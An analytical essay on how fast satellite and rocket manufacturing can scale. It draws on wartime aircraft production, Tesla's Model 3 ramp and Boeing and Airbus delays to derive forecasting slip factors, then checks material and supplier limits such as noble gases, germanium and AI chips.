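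Testing is probably the largest difference. A carmaker proves the design and the process first, and then each car needs only a short check at the end of the line. An airline's new jet has to fly before its buyer accepts it, and SpaceX test-fires every engine. A satellite needs still more checks, because nobody can repair it in orbit. Eccles, Hastings and Juranek (2020), of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, describe the traditional sequence as build, inspect, rework, test, troubleshoot and retest. The first satellite of a design built this way took more than seven years on average from contract to launch, and later copies took three.

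They recommend that makers of large constellations put nearly all of this effort into the first units. Engineers would stress prototypes until they fail, use the results to set a lighter test for each production satellite, and finish debugging the line before mass production starts. They also recommend run-at-rate, a carmakers' procedure in which each supplier must show that it can make parts as fast as the final line will use them. The same procedure would be a good test of the claimed capacities of Chinese satellite factories.

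The leading makers haven't followed the paper's advice to finish the design first. Amazon's rework at Kirkland supports that advice, but SpaceX raised Starlink output while redesigning the satellites several times, which suggests that a company can keep changing the design if it makes most of the parts itself.

Part counts and tolerances matter too. A car has about 30,000 parts by the usual count, and a 737 has several hundred thousand. SpaceX doesn't publish a count for Starlink, but each phased-array antenna contains many small radio elements that have to work together. A car door can usually be a millimetre out of position without anyone noticing, but a satellite's laser links have to stay aimed at another satellite hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

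Satellite plants also need clean assembly areas. Amazon treats most of its Kirkland factory as a clean space where staff wear special clothing, because static electricity can damage the electronics. Those electronics probably account for much of a satellite's cost. Starlink satellites have improved between versions mostly by gaining data capacity per kilogram, rather than by costing less per kilogram, much as laptops improve from one model to the next.

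### Is a satellite more like a car, a laptop or an aircraft?

Like a laptop, a Starlink satellite contains chips, circuit boards and batteries and lasts three to five years. Its maker can also accept a small failure rate, as a laptop maker can but an airline can't, because a network of thousands can lose a few satellites without customers noticing. Amazon also took its faster test methods from consumer electronics. Satellites don't need the safety certificate that airliners do. Boeing announced the 737 MAX 10 in 2017 and received its US certificate in October 2026, according to *Boeing поставил в октябре 49 самолетов и получил 165 заказов* (2026). SpaceX went from its V1 Starlink to the V3 in less time.

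Satellite assembly is closer to car assembly. Satellites used to stand still for long periods while technicians worked on them by hand, but newer plants move them steadily from station to station. Amazon has recruited people from the car and aircraft industries for its satellite plant because they know mass production. Satellites are most like aircraft in the labour needed to build them, at least at Amazon's present volumes.

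For forecasting, a satellite is best treated as electronics that must be assembled as carefully as an aircraft. Electronics production has a good record of growing quickly, as it did at SpaceX's terminal factory in Texas. Careful assembly and testing will probably slow growth more, and better automation would help most there. Rocket stages are more like aircraft overall, because they are mostly large, thin metal shells with engines attached, and manufacturers build them in the hundreds at most.

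SpaceX expects to be the first and only company "to manufacture satellites at the scale of automotive manufacturing". Its goal of a million tonnes of satellites a year would be 12 times the weight of all the airliners delivered in 2025 but less than 1% of the weight of that year's cars. If each satellite weighed 1.7 tonnes, like a V3, the company would need to finish one every 54 seconds. That is the pace of one busy car plant, so the comparison with car manufacturing is fairly accurate for the speed of a production line but greatly overstates the total volume.

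### American aircraft in the Second World War

Wartime conversion is the main precedent for moving a country's industry from one complex product to another. Historians usually quote these official counts of American military aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft built | Doubling time since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 8 months |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 9 months |
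| 1943 | 85,900 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 6 years |

Over the five years, output doubled about five and a half times, or once every 11 months. SpaceX's present tonnage would need to double slightly fewer times to match the airliner industry's. Counting aircraft understates the growth, because the share of heavy bombers rose.

Conditions for expanding American aircraft production in World War II were unusually good. Millions of Americans were out of work in 1939, and the government paid for most of the new factories and bought everything they made. It also ordered carmakers to stop building civilian cars in early 1942, which freed workers and machines. Manufacturers still ran short of machine tools at first and worried about aluminium, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020).

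### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

The best-known conversion is Ford's bomber plant near Detroit. Other companies were already building the four-engined B-24, but their plants could build one a day at best, according to Assembly Magazine. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, promised one an hour. Business Insider quotes him as saying that comparing a Ford car with a B-24 was like comparing "a garage with a skyscraper".

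| Date | Willow Run |
|---|---|
| March 1941 | Ford signs a $480 million contract for 800 bombers and 1,200 kits of parts |
| October 1942 | first bomber finished |
| All of 1942 | 56 bombers |
| January 1943 | 37 in the month |
| April 1944 | 453 in the month |
| September 1944 | Ford plans 650 a month |
| June 1945 | last bomber, after 6,792 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits |

Ford took 19 months to finish its first B-24 bomber and 37 months to reach the promised rate. From January 1943 to April 1944, output doubled roughly every four months. The date of the first bomber is from *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II* on Airplanes Online, a hobbyists' site, and the early output is from SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*.

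The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum's account, blames much of the delay on the government, which kept changing the design. Ford cut its parts with hard steel dies, which were precise and durable but expensive to replace after each change. The museum's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly* also notes that aircraft needed constant changes, which suited an assembly line badly. SpaceX decides for itself when to change the design of its Starlink satellites, so its record with them is not a clear counterexample.

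Ford never built 650 B-24s a month, although Assembly Magazine gives that as the plant's peak capacity. The government cut its B-24 orders just as that rate came within reach, because it wanted longer-range B-29s for the war against Japan. The fast growth was nearly over anyway, since 650 a month was only half a doubling above the April record.

An empty B-24 weighed about 16.5 tonnes, so the plant built some 7,500 tonnes of aircraft in April 1944, more than three times the mass SpaceX launched in 2025. At that rate, a year's output would be about 90,000 tonnes, slightly more than Boeing and Airbus delivered in 2025. The plant employed up to 42,000 people. If all of them worked one nine-hour shift on each of 26 working days, a bomber took about 22,000 labour hours, or 1,300 per tonne, and somewhat less after allowing for the kits they also made. So even a carmaker with a moving line needed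 about as much labour per tonne as Amazon needs now.

Car-making methods may not have been the main reason Ford built bombers so quickly. General Aviation News gives a 1944 peak of 16 B-17s a day, a rate usually credited to Boeing's Seattle plant alone. Ford's Willow Run plant averaged 17 B-24s a day in its record month, and the two aircraft weighed about the same. Boeing, an established aircraft company with enough money, workers and orders, therefore came close to Ford's rate with its own methods.

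### New factories or converted ones?

Willow Run was a new factory on farmland, one of the largest in the world, with 3.5 million square feet (325,000 square metres) of floor space. Ford supplied managers, toolmakers and methods, but it had to redraw the blueprints, order custom tools and train most of the workers.

The same was true of the country as a whole. By the figures historians usually quote, floor space for making airframes, engines and propellers grew about twelvefold, from about 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to more than 160 million by the end of 1943, and most of the added space was newly built. Annual aircraft production rose 46-fold between 1939 and 1944. Added space therefore accounts for a factor of about 12, and other changes, including extra shifts, faster work and parts from converted plants, for a factor of about four. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds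 of the gain came from added factory space and at most a third from conversion. This split is approximate because the floor-space figures include some converted buildings and leave out many subcontractors.

Converted car plants mattered most for components. Carmakers built more than half of the country's wartime aircraft engines, by the industry's own count, but less than a tenth of the complete aircraft. An aircraft engine is closer than a whole aircraft to what a car plant already makes, and the same machine tools can cut parts for both car and aircraft engines. By the same reasoning, the easiest switch for today's car industry would be to satellite parts such as batteries, wiring, motors and circuit boards. Geely, the Chinese carmaker, has gone further and built a plant for complete satellites, though it runs far below its claimed capacity.

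## Allowing for production ramps that fail or run late

Manufacturers usually announce the rate a new production line will reach and the date when it will get there, and many miss the date. Ford's first B-24s came late, and SpaceX still builds far fewer Raptors than Musk promised in 2021. A forecaster who has only a promise to work from can discount it by a slip factor taken from past promises:

slip factor = actual time to reach the rate / promised time to reach it.

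The slip factor is the time a company took to reach a production rate divided by the time it promised, with both measured from the same date. If a company promised a rate after one year of production and took two, the slip factor is 2. The doubling time increases by the same factor, because output went through the same number of doublings in twice the time.

### Tesla's 5,000 cars a week

Tesla, the electric carmaker that Musk also runs, began building the Model 3, its first mass-market car, in July 2017. In August Tesla (2017) told shareholders it was confident of making just over 1,500 that quarter and 5,000 a week by the end of the year, and that it planned to reach 10,000 a week during 2018. Musk said people should have "zero concern" about the 10,000 target, according to Electrek's *Tesla Model 3* (2017).

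| Quarter | Cars built | Average a week | Weekly rate promised by the end of the quarter | Built in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | 260 | 20 | | |
| Q4 2017 | 2,425 | 190 | 5,000 | 793 |
| Q1 2018 | 9,766 | 750 | 5,000, later cut to 2,500 | just over 2,000 |
| Q2 2018 | 28,578 | 2,200 | 5,000 | 5,031 |
| Q3 2018 | about 53,000 | 4,100 | 6,000 | 5,300 |
| Q4 2018 | about 61,000 | 4,700 | 10,000 | |
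| Q1 2019 | 62,950 | 4,800 | | |
| Q2 2019 | 72,531 | 5,600 | | |

Axios' *Tesla reports jump in electric Model 3 production* (2018) gives the first two quarterly totals. *Tesla Breaks Production Records With 80,000 Vehicles in Q3, Report Says* (Reints, 2018) reports Electrek's estimate for the third quarter of 2018. The 2019 totals come from Tesla (2019) and InsideEVs (2019).

Tesla postponed its target of 5,000 cars a week twice, first to late March 2018 and then to the end of June, as Fortune (2018) reported. It made 5,031 cars in the last seven days of June, according to Tesla (2018). Tesla had promised to reach the target rate six months after starting production but took twelve, so the slip factor was 2.

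That figure is based on a single week. Tesla first averaged more than 5,000 a week over a full quarter in the second quarter of 2019, about 22 months after production started, which gives a slip factor of 3.7. The target of 10,000 a week slipped further. In the last quarter of 2019 Tesla built 86,958 Model 3s, or 6,700 a week.

The June run rate was still a good forecast. At 5,031 cars a week, Tesla would have built about 262,000 in a year, and it built about 250,000 over the next four quarters. Extrapolating the earlier growth would have misled a forecaster, because the doubling time for quarterly output rose from six weeks between the end of 2017 and early 2018 to 15 months by late 2018.

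### Too many robots

More than 450,000 people had reserved a Model 3, but for months the main obstacle to production was a line at Tesla's Nevada battery factory that packed cells into modules. Outside suppliers had done key parts of the first two of the line's four zones, and Tesla (2017) said in November that it had been forced to take over and redesign those parts. Some other lines had already made enough parts for 1,000 cars a week in short bursts.

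Musk's answer at the time was more automation. In Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), he talked of adding robots at choke points and called speed "the ultimate weapon". By May 2018, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" and said it had replaced robots with manual or semi-automated work in parts of the module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of final assembly. The semi-automated lines largely cleared the battery bottleneck. Tesla also had to stop production to make changes. Jenkins (2018), in *Tesla Model 3 Production Temporarily Suspended for a Second Time*, reported a halt of four to five days in April, after an earlier one in February.

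Final assembly was at risk of becoming the next bottleneck. Tesla had designed its main assembly line, GA3, to use hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, but the lifters broke down too often. So Tesla put up a simpler line, GA4, under a large tent beside its factory in Fremont, California. According to Tesla (2018), GA4 was laid out much like the company's older lines and matched GA3 on quality and cost. GA4 built about 1,000 of the 5,031 cars, so without it Tesla would have missed its target a third time.

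Tesla risked its schedule to automate one of the cheapest steps in building a Model 3. Final assembly, excluding parts, accounted for only about 3% of the car's cost, so the robots on GA3 could never have saved much money.

SpaceX's filing describes a five-step method, "The Algorithm", in which engineers question the requirements, delete unnecessary parts and steps, optimise what remains, speed it up, and finally automate, but only proven processes. SpaceX trained its staff hard in the method. A speaker quoted in Aviation Week's *The Algorithm* said it was "drilled into our minds".

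In an interview quoted in GitLab's *Iteration at SpaceX*, Musk said he had made the mistake of going backwards through all five steps multiple times. His best-known example is from the Model 3 battery line, where robots glued fibreglass mats onto the battery packs. He tried to improve the robots, then to speed them up, and only later asked what the mats were for. The battery team thought they reduced noise, and the noise team thought they were for fire safety. Tests showed the mats made no difference, so Tesla removed them.

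The drawback of automating early is that it makes a process harder to change. A worker can switch to a new method the same day, but a robot cell has to be reprogrammed or rebuilt, just as Ford had to replace its steel dies at Willow Run. Some automation can still be worthwhile. Tesla kept body welding, painting and battery pack assembly highly automated, and labour per car fell by more than 30% between the second and third quarters of 2018, according to Tesla (2018).

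Tesla's next factory, in Shanghai, started production early. In August 2018 Tesla expected the plant's first cars in about three years. By the end of 2019, less than 12 months after breaking ground, the plant had built almost 1,000, according to Tesla (2020). That is a slip factor of about 0.5 for first cars, though not for full output. Tesla had already debugged the car and knew which robots to leave out, and the Chinese authorities wanted the plant built quickly.

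### The Boeing 787

Boeing launched the programme for the 787, an airliner with a mostly carbon-fibre structure, in April 2004 and promised the first delivery for May 2008. It handed much of the design and most of the manufacturing to suppliers. They were supposed to deliver large sections with wiring and pipes already installed, so that workers near Seattle could join the sections into an aircraft in about three days.

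The first sections of the Boeing 787 arrived unfinished, and workers in the final assembly hall had to finish the suppliers' work without the suppliers' tools or, in some cases, complete paperwork. Boeing also ran short of the special fasteners that hold the structure together, because few companies made them. When Boeing showed the first 787 to the public in July 2007, the aircraft was largely an empty shell with temporary fasteners.

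| Boeing's announcement | First delivery promised | Months added | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | May 2008 | | |
| October 2007 | late 2008 | 6 | unfinished sections, missing parts |
| January 2008 | early 2009 | 3 | unfinished sections |
| April 2008 | third quarter of 2009 | 6 | unfinished sections, rework |
| December 2008 | first quarter of 2010 | 6 | strike, wrongly fitted fasteners |
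| August 2009 | fourth quarter of 2010 | 9 | weak joint between wing and body |
| August 2010 | early 2011 | 3 | late engine |
| January 2011 | third quarter of 2011 | 7 | fire on a test flight |

Boeing delivered the first 787 in September 2011, 89 months after launching the program rather than the planned 49, a slip factor of 1.8. It had planned to deliver 112 by the end of 2009 and passed that total in December 2013, a slip factor of 1.7 measured from the program's launch. The ramp was much closer to plan once deliveries began, taking 27 months from the first delivery to the 112th compared with the planned 20.

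Each revised date was also too optimistic, except the last. In October 2007 Boeing said the first delivery was 14 months away, but it took 47. In August 2009 it said 15 months, but it took 25. Tesla's second promised date for the Model 3 was three months too early, and its third was accurate. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that a company's revised date allows enough time.

While Boeing fixed these problems, it kept building aircraft and parked dozens of them to finish or modify later. It couldn't sell the first three test aircraft and took a charge of about $2.5 billion on them. Its accounting method spreads production costs over many hundreds of aircraft, so it deferred the extra cost of the early ones, expecting later sales to cover it. This deferred production cost peaked at more than $28 billion in early 2016, or roughly $70 million for each 787 delivered by then.

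Boeing delivered 158 787s in 2019. It then stopped deliveries from late 2020 to March 2021, and again from May 2021 to August 2022, after finding gaps between fuselage sections that were wider than its specifications allowed. It delivered 14 of the aircraft in 2021 while more than 100 finished ones sat undelivered. Counting assembled aircraft that year would have badly overstated the rate at which Boeing was producing deliverable aircraft.

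### Airbus and its engines

Airbus's trouble increasing production comes mostly from one part. In 2021 it asked suppliers to prepare for building 75 A320-family aircraft a month by 2025. It later moved the target to 2026, then to 2027, and in early 2026 lowered it to 70 to 75 a month by the end of 2027. It delivered 607 in 2025, about 51 a month, down from 642 in 2019. Counted from 2021, the slip factor will be at least 1.4.

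Engine supply was the main limit on Airbus's output for much of this time. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney disclosed that contaminated metal powder had weakened parts in engines already flying, so it had to inspect and repair those engines while supplying Airbus with new ones. By mid-2025 Airbus had about 60 finished aircraft parked without engines. Late that year it also found faulty fuselage panels and cut its delivery target.

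Airbus is much better at forecasting a single year.

| Year | Target at the start of the year, all models | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 720 | 661 |
| 2023 | 720 | 735 |
| 2024 | 800 | 766 |
| 2025 | 820 | 793 |
| 2026 | 870 | about 710 by the end of November |

From 2022 to 2025 it came within 8% of its target every year. If it equals its monthly record of 138 in December 2026, it will end the year about 3% short. Applying a slip factor of 1.8 to this kind of guidance would be a mistake, because an established line already has most of the parts and workers it needs for the next year. The large errors occur in promises that depend on the line growing for several years.

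### What larger samples show

Famous production ramps are a biased sample because people write about the ones that went wrong. Studies with a fixed sample reduce this bias, though they seldom cover assembly lines. The closest is a 1981 RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical and fuel plants by Merrow, Phillips and Myers. More than half the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Each process step that no commercial plant had used before cut output in that period by about ten percentage points of design capacity. Handling solid materials, which jam and clog, cut it by about 18 points.

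In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects, from railways to software, finished on budget and on time. Solar farms ran over budget by about 1% on average and nuclear plants by 120%. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, while each nuclear plant is close to a new design.

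Both results suggest a smaller discount for a second Starlink line that copies the first, and a larger one for a line with several untried steps, such as Starship's, with its reusable heat shield. Neither sample provides slip factors for satellites or rockets, so the size of the discount is a judgement.

### Discounting a new promise

1. Write down the promised rate, the promised date, and whether one good week would count as success or only a quarterly average.
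2. Collect past ramps that resemble the new one, including some that went smoothly and some by the same company.
3. Divide the actual time by the promised time for each, counted from the same kind of starting point. Record a ramp that has not yet reached its rate as "more than" the factor so far.
4. Multiply the new promise by the median factor, and use the low and high factors as a range. A mean doesn't work, because a ramp that never arrives has no finite factor.
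5. Set aside some probability that the line never reaches the rate.
6. If the company announces a delay, repeat the calculation on the new remaining time.

| Promise | Promised months | Actual months | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai, first cars | 36 | 17 | 0.5 |
| Airbus, 75 A320s a month | 55 | at least 79 | at least 1.4 |
| Model 3, 10,000 a week | 18 | more than 30 | more than 1.7 |
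| 787, 112 delivered | 68 | 116 | 1.7 |
| 787, first delivery | 49 | 89 | 1.8 |
| Model 3, 5,000 in one week | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Model 3, 5,000 a week over a quarter | 6 | 22 | 3.7 |

The middle value in this list is about 1.7 or 1.8. It is a rough guide because the seven rows come from only three companies.

SpaceX aims to reach 10,000 launches a year in five or six years. It would get there in 9 to 11 years if the ramp takes 1.8 times as long as planned, and in about 20 years if it takes 3.7 times as long. Even over 9 to 11 years, launches would have to double every 18 to 22 months, which is faster than Falcon's recent pace. There is also a fair chance that SpaceX will never reach the target, since it dropped its goal of building 30 Falcon boosters a year.

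Promises of first units within a few months need a smaller discount. In June 2026 SpaceX expected Starship to start carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, and Starship did so in September. SpaceX also expects to launch its first AI computing satellites as early as 2028, which was at least 19 months away in June. Multiplying that wait by the 787's factor for a first delivery would move the earliest launch to about spring 2029.

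### What AI could shorten

AI able to do most engineering and office work would probably have helped with many of these delays. At Tesla, the slow part was largely redesigning the module line and reprogramming its robots. At Boeing, better tracking would have shown months earlier that suppliers were behind, and better structural analysis might have caught the weak wing joint before Boeing built it. The three delays for unfinished sections and missing parts added 15 months, and the joint added nine. If AI had removed all 24 months, the first 787 would still have been 16 months late, a slip factor of 1.3. That is an optimistic case, because better tracking could not have fixed the shortage of fasteners.

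Other causes involve waiting for something physical or for someone's approval:

- Carbon-fibre parts have to cure in a heated pressure vessel, and the solid propellant in a rocket motor needs days to set.
- The 787 spent 20 months in flight tests, where Boeing had planned about nine, and the regulator would not certify it without them.
- Airbus's parked aircraft needed engines, and Pratt & Whitney could raise output only as fast as its own suppliers of forgings and castings.

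AI could shorten some of these waits by running tests in parallel or choosing materials that cure faster. Regulators might also accept more simulation, but in 2021 and 2022 Boeing waited over a year for approval of its plan to inspect and repair its 787s.

Better robots would remove other causes of failure and delay. Robots as adaptable as people could have brought parts to Tesla's GA3 line without the lifters that kept failing, and a strike couldn't stop them. However, a company with very capable AI might repeat Tesla's mistake faster, by automating steps that engineers had not yet shown to work or could have eliminated.

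Faster engineering could shorten ramps but raise their slip factors. Suppose a company plans 12 months of engineering work, but the engineering takes 18 months and unplanned waits for parts and approvals add six more. The slip factor is 24/12, or 2. If AI makes the engineering five times faster but doesn't shorten the waits, the plan shrinks to 2.4 months and the actual time to 3.6 plus 6, or 9.6 months, so the slip factor rises to 4. Applying the factor of 2 from the human-run ramp would predict only 4.8 months. For a factory that AI runs, it is therefore safer to estimate the waiting time separately and add it.

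## Checking whether parts and materials can keep up

Parts shortages delayed production at both Airbus and Boeing, so a projection that multiplies satellite or rocket output also has to account for whether suppliers can keep up. Most raw materials in space hardware are plentiful enough for output to grow a thousandfold. The constraints are a few rare gases and metals, advanced chips, and parts that only one or two companies have shown they can make.

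### Multiply and compare

The check starts with a list of what one satellite or engine consumes. Multiply each item by the number built per year, then by 10, 100 and 1,000, and compare the results with world output. If one unit takes c kilograms, the factory builds N units a year and the world makes W kilograms, then the factory would use all of it once production had grown by a factor of

M = W / (c × N).

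If M is 8, demand reaches the total supply, W, after three doublings. Problems start earlier, because other buyers already use nearly all of W, and a newcomer who wants even a tenth of a small market will probably push up the price. But W can grow too.

The table applies this to the Redmond factory's 3,640 Starlinks, or 2,090 tonnes, a year. It assumes each satellite has about 100 square metres of solar array and a 20 kWh battery, and is 2.5% propellant by mass. The world figures are rounded, and those for the rarest materials could be wrong by a third. Bold marks the first column in which use reaches world output.

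| Input | World output a year | Share used now | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, if satellites were nothing else | 73 million tonnes | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1,500 GWh | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Silicon solar cells | 650 GW | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 13% |
| Argon | at least 700,000 tonnes | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Krypton, if it replaced argon | about 500 tonnes | 10% | **100%** | 10 times | 100 times |
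| Xenon, if it replaced argon | about 70 tonnes | 75% | **7 times** | 70 times | 700 times |
| Germanium, if gallium arsenide cells replaced silicon | about 200 tonnes | **100%** | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Starlink could not have reached its present size with the propellant and solar cells that most satellites used before it.

### Why Starlink changed propellants

Starlink satellites use Hall thrusters, which use electricity to strip electrons from gas atoms and throw the atoms out at around 20 km per second. Climbing to orbit, countering drag for years and coming back down takes a total speed change of perhaps 500 metres per second. Dividing 500 by 20,000 gives the 2.5% in the table, which is the gas's share of the satellite's mass. That is about 14 kg of gas for each V2 Mini and 52 tonnes a year for the factory.

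Engineers have traditionally preferred xenon as a thruster propellant because it is heavy, easy to ionise and simple to store. But *KHT*, the European Space Agency's account of a project to test krypton in a 5-kilowatt thruster, cites xenon's high and fluctuating price as the reason to look for an alternative. Xenon makes up less than one part in ten million of the air, and producers recover it as a by-product at very large oxygen plants, many of which serve steelworks. Nobody builds such a plant for the xenon alone, so output responds slowly to price. Engineers estimate that crewed Mars missions with xenon thrusters would need about 250 tonnes of the gas, or three and a half years of world supply.

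SpaceX chose krypton as the thruster propellant for its V1 Starlink satellites in 2019 and argon for the V2 Mini in 2023. Gizmodo's *A new era for Starlink* describes argon as the cheaper alternative to xenon. In 2020, Starlink probably needed about 2% of the world's krypton output. If the satellites still used krypton, Starlink would need 10% at the present production rate, and more than 100% in about seven years if tonnage kept doubling every 2.2 years.

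The change to argon raised that limit from ten times present output to more than 10,000 times. Argon is nearly 1% of the air, and ordinary oxygen plants can separate it. But argon atoms are lighter and harder to ionise, so a thruster needs more electrical power for the same push. Other satellite makers face the same choice. ESA has a project to develop an argon thruster for large constellations, and its *ARTES AT Kr* describes a small thruster designed for krypton because the gas is available and cheap.

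### Solar cells, chips and lasers

Large satellites traditionally use gallium arsenide solar cells, made of thin layers grown on a germanium wafer. These convert about 30% of sunlight into electricity, compared with about 22% for silicon, and resist radiation better. They also cost many times more per watt, and the few companies that make them probably produce only megawatts' worth a year. A Starlink with such cells would carry around 56 kg of germanium, so the Redmond factory alone would need the whole world's supply. By most accounts SpaceX uses silicon, which requires larger arrays but which the solar industry already makes in bulk.

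Radio chips are less of a problem. Even if each satellite contained 10,000 of them, building satellites at a thousand times today's rate would take about 36 billion chips a year, a few percent of the roughly one trillion chips of all kinds that the world makes annually. Starlink's customer terminals probably already use a few billion a year. The circuit board industry supplies every phone and car, but since 2025 makers of the most advanced boards have run short of a special glass cloth they use.

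SpaceX may well account for most of the world's output of laser terminals and reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a satellite without using propellant), so world output is a poor benchmark for these parts. The company makes almost 11,000 lasers a year and, by its own count, had more than 23,000 in orbit at the end of March 2026. If each satellite has four wheels, it also needs nearly 15,000 wheels a year. The check has to look instead at the optics, bearings and magnets inside these parts, which other industries buy in far larger quantities. The difficulty is in building the finished part. In August 2024, Mynaric, a German maker of laser terminals, cut its revenue forecast for the year by more than half because it couldn't get its production line working properly.

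### A million tonnes of satellites a year

SpaceX's goal of a million tonnes a year is for AI computing satellites. At 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, that would add 100 gigawatts a year. The test results differ widely for aluminium, silicon cells and AI chips.

Aluminium would be easy to supply. Even if the satellites were made entirely of it, they would use 1.4% of the 73 million tonnes smelters produce in a year.

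In orbit, a silicon cell receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre and might supply 250 watts after losses from heat and gaps between cells, so a hundred gigawatts would take 400 square kilometres of array. On the ground, makers would rate the same area at about 90 gigawatts, or 14% of the 650 gigawatts of solar panels the world produces in a year. The cells would contain about 120,000 tonnes of silicon, roughly an eighth of the satellites' mass. SpaceX told investors that it doesn't expect a shortage of solar panels for this plan, and these figures support that for silicon, especially as panel factories have a lot of idle capacity. However, more than 95% of the world's solar wafers come from China, so an American buyer could have trouble getting them long before the world ran short. Gallium arsenide cells would need about 200,000 tonnes of germanium, a thousand times annual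 world output.

AI processors are the scarce input. Musk put the world's output of AI computing hardware at roughly 20 gigawatts a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. He was arguing for a new chip factory, so he had a reason to pick a low number. If he is right, the satellites would need five times the current world output, and SpaceX's smaller plan of 10 gigawatts a year would need half of it.

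SpaceX reported that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors draw about 220 megawatts in its data centre, or 2 kilowatts each. At that power, 100 gigawatts a year would require 50 million processors. If a silicon wafer yields about 20 working processors, that is 2.5 million wafers a year, or about 210,000 a month, not counting memory.

### Engines, tanks and propellant

The next table starts from annual rates of about 150 Raptors, 165 Falcon upper stages, five Starship upper stages and four Starship boosters. It assumes that half of a 1.5-tonne Raptor is nickel alloy and that the thin nozzle extension on a Falcon upper stage weighs about 100 kg.

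| Input | Used now (tonnes a year) | World output (tonnes a year) | Use equals world output at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel, Starship | 1,700 | 62 million | ×36,000 |
| Niobium, Falcon nozzles | 15 | 110,000 | ×7,000 |
| Nickel superalloys, Raptor | 110 | about 300,000 | ×2,700 |
| Hafnium, Falcon nozzles | 1.7 | about 80 | ×50 |

Turbopumps need nickel superalloys, which keep their strength at high temperature. Copper alloys line the combustion chamber because they carry heat away quickly, and the world produces 27 million tonnes of copper a year, far more than rocket makers need. Hafnium is a less obvious supply risk. It makes up about a tenth of the niobium alloy in the nozzle, and refiners get it mainly as a by-product of purifying zirconium for nuclear reactors. Its price more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2023. Starship avoids the problem because its vacuum engines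 cool the nozzle with fuel and don't need the alloy.

Large castings and forgings are harder to judge by tonnage. Only a few foundries and forges can make big superalloy parts without flaws, and they also supply jet engines and power-station turbines. Since 2025, buyers of large gas turbines have faced waits of several years, largely because of demand from data centres. SpaceX says its own data centres depend on access to turbines, so its AI business may be competing with engine makers for the same foundries.

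3D-printing metal engine parts avoids some castings but requires printers. If a Raptor contains 300 kg of printed metal and a machine prints five tonnes a year, SpaceX needs about nine machines to make 150 engines a year. Making a thousand times as many engines would take about 9,000 machines, more than two years of world sales at the 2023 rate of just under 4,000 a year.

A Starship uses about 3,900 tonnes of liquid oxygen and 1,100 tonnes of methane per launch. Putting a million tonnes into orbit would take 10,000 fully loaded launches, which would use 39 million tonnes of oxygen and 11 million tonnes of methane. That much methane is about a tenth of annual US exports of liquefied natural gas. Making the oxygen in one year would take more than 20 of the largest air separation plants and about two gigawatts of electricity. The air those plants process would contain around two million tonnes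 of argon, about 80 times what the satellites' thrusters need, but only 560 tonnes of krypton. SpaceX's steps towards its planned launch rate include air separation and methane liquefaction plants beside its launch sites, and enough power to run them.

Solid rocket motors depend on ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen and makes up about 70% of the propellant. An explosion in May 1988 destroyed one of the two US plants, and since the 1990s the country has had one main producer, American Pacific in Utah. The company has said it can make about 13,600 tonnes a year. A Vulcan rocket with six solid boosters, the version that carries Amazon's satellites, uses about 200 tonnes of perchlorate, so 25 such flights a year would take more than a third of that capacity, and missile makers want the rest. Starship and Falcon have no solid boosters, so SpaceX's plans don't depend on this supply.

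### Few suppliers, slow approval

Having only one or two approved suppliers holds up production more often than a shortage of raw materials, which rarely stops a line. To get approved, a supplier has to make samples by the exact process it will use in production, and the buyer tests them, often to destruction. Testing a thruster for a full 5,000-hour life takes about seven months, even running continuously. If the supplier later changes a furnace or a powder, the buyer has to repeat some of the tests.

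SpaceX warned investors that some key materials and products, which it doesn't name, each come from a single source, and that qualifying a new supplier can take a long time and may fail. Georgetown Law's *SpaceX and the Evolving Defense-Industrial Problem* argues that smaller firms keep disappearing from the wider American defence industry, which shares many of SpaceX's suppliers.

| Date | What ran short | Why |
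|---|---|---|
| From February 2022 | neon, krypton and xenon | Russia's invasion closed gas purifiers in Ukraine |
| 2022–2023 | hafnium | demand grew faster than the by-product supply |
| 2024 | laser terminals for US military satellites | makers struggled to raise output |
| December 2024 | gallium and germanium in the US | China banned exports, then suspended the ban a year later |
| From April 2025 | rare-earth magnets | China began requiring export licences |
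| From late 2025 | memory chips | AI data centres bought much of the output |

Supplier delays are a bigger problem when output grows faster. If a supplier needs L years to add capacity and the buyer's output doubles every T years, the supplier must start building today for 2^(L/T) times present demand. With a two-year lead time, that is about 1.9 times present demand if output doubles every 2.2 years, and 16 times if it doubles every six months. Few suppliers would risk a 16-fold expansion without a guaranteed order, and a customer that wanted one would probably have to pay for the new plant.

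### Making the parts in-house

When a supplier can't keep up, SpaceX usually makes the part itself. It says it makes about 80% of Starship in-house, and it also makes some of the tools. Making parts in-house lets SpaceX change a design without waiting for a supplier to agree, and it doesn't have to wait behind a supplier's other customers. SpaceX also buys from Musk's other companies. Electrek (2026) reported that SpaceX bought $144 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, up from $4 million the year before.

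Even so, SpaceX's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, according to *SpaceX's $75 Billion Raise Is a Supplier Risk Event* (Patton, 2026). A company that starts making a part itself still depends on the machines and materials needed to make it, and someone has to expand the supply of those.

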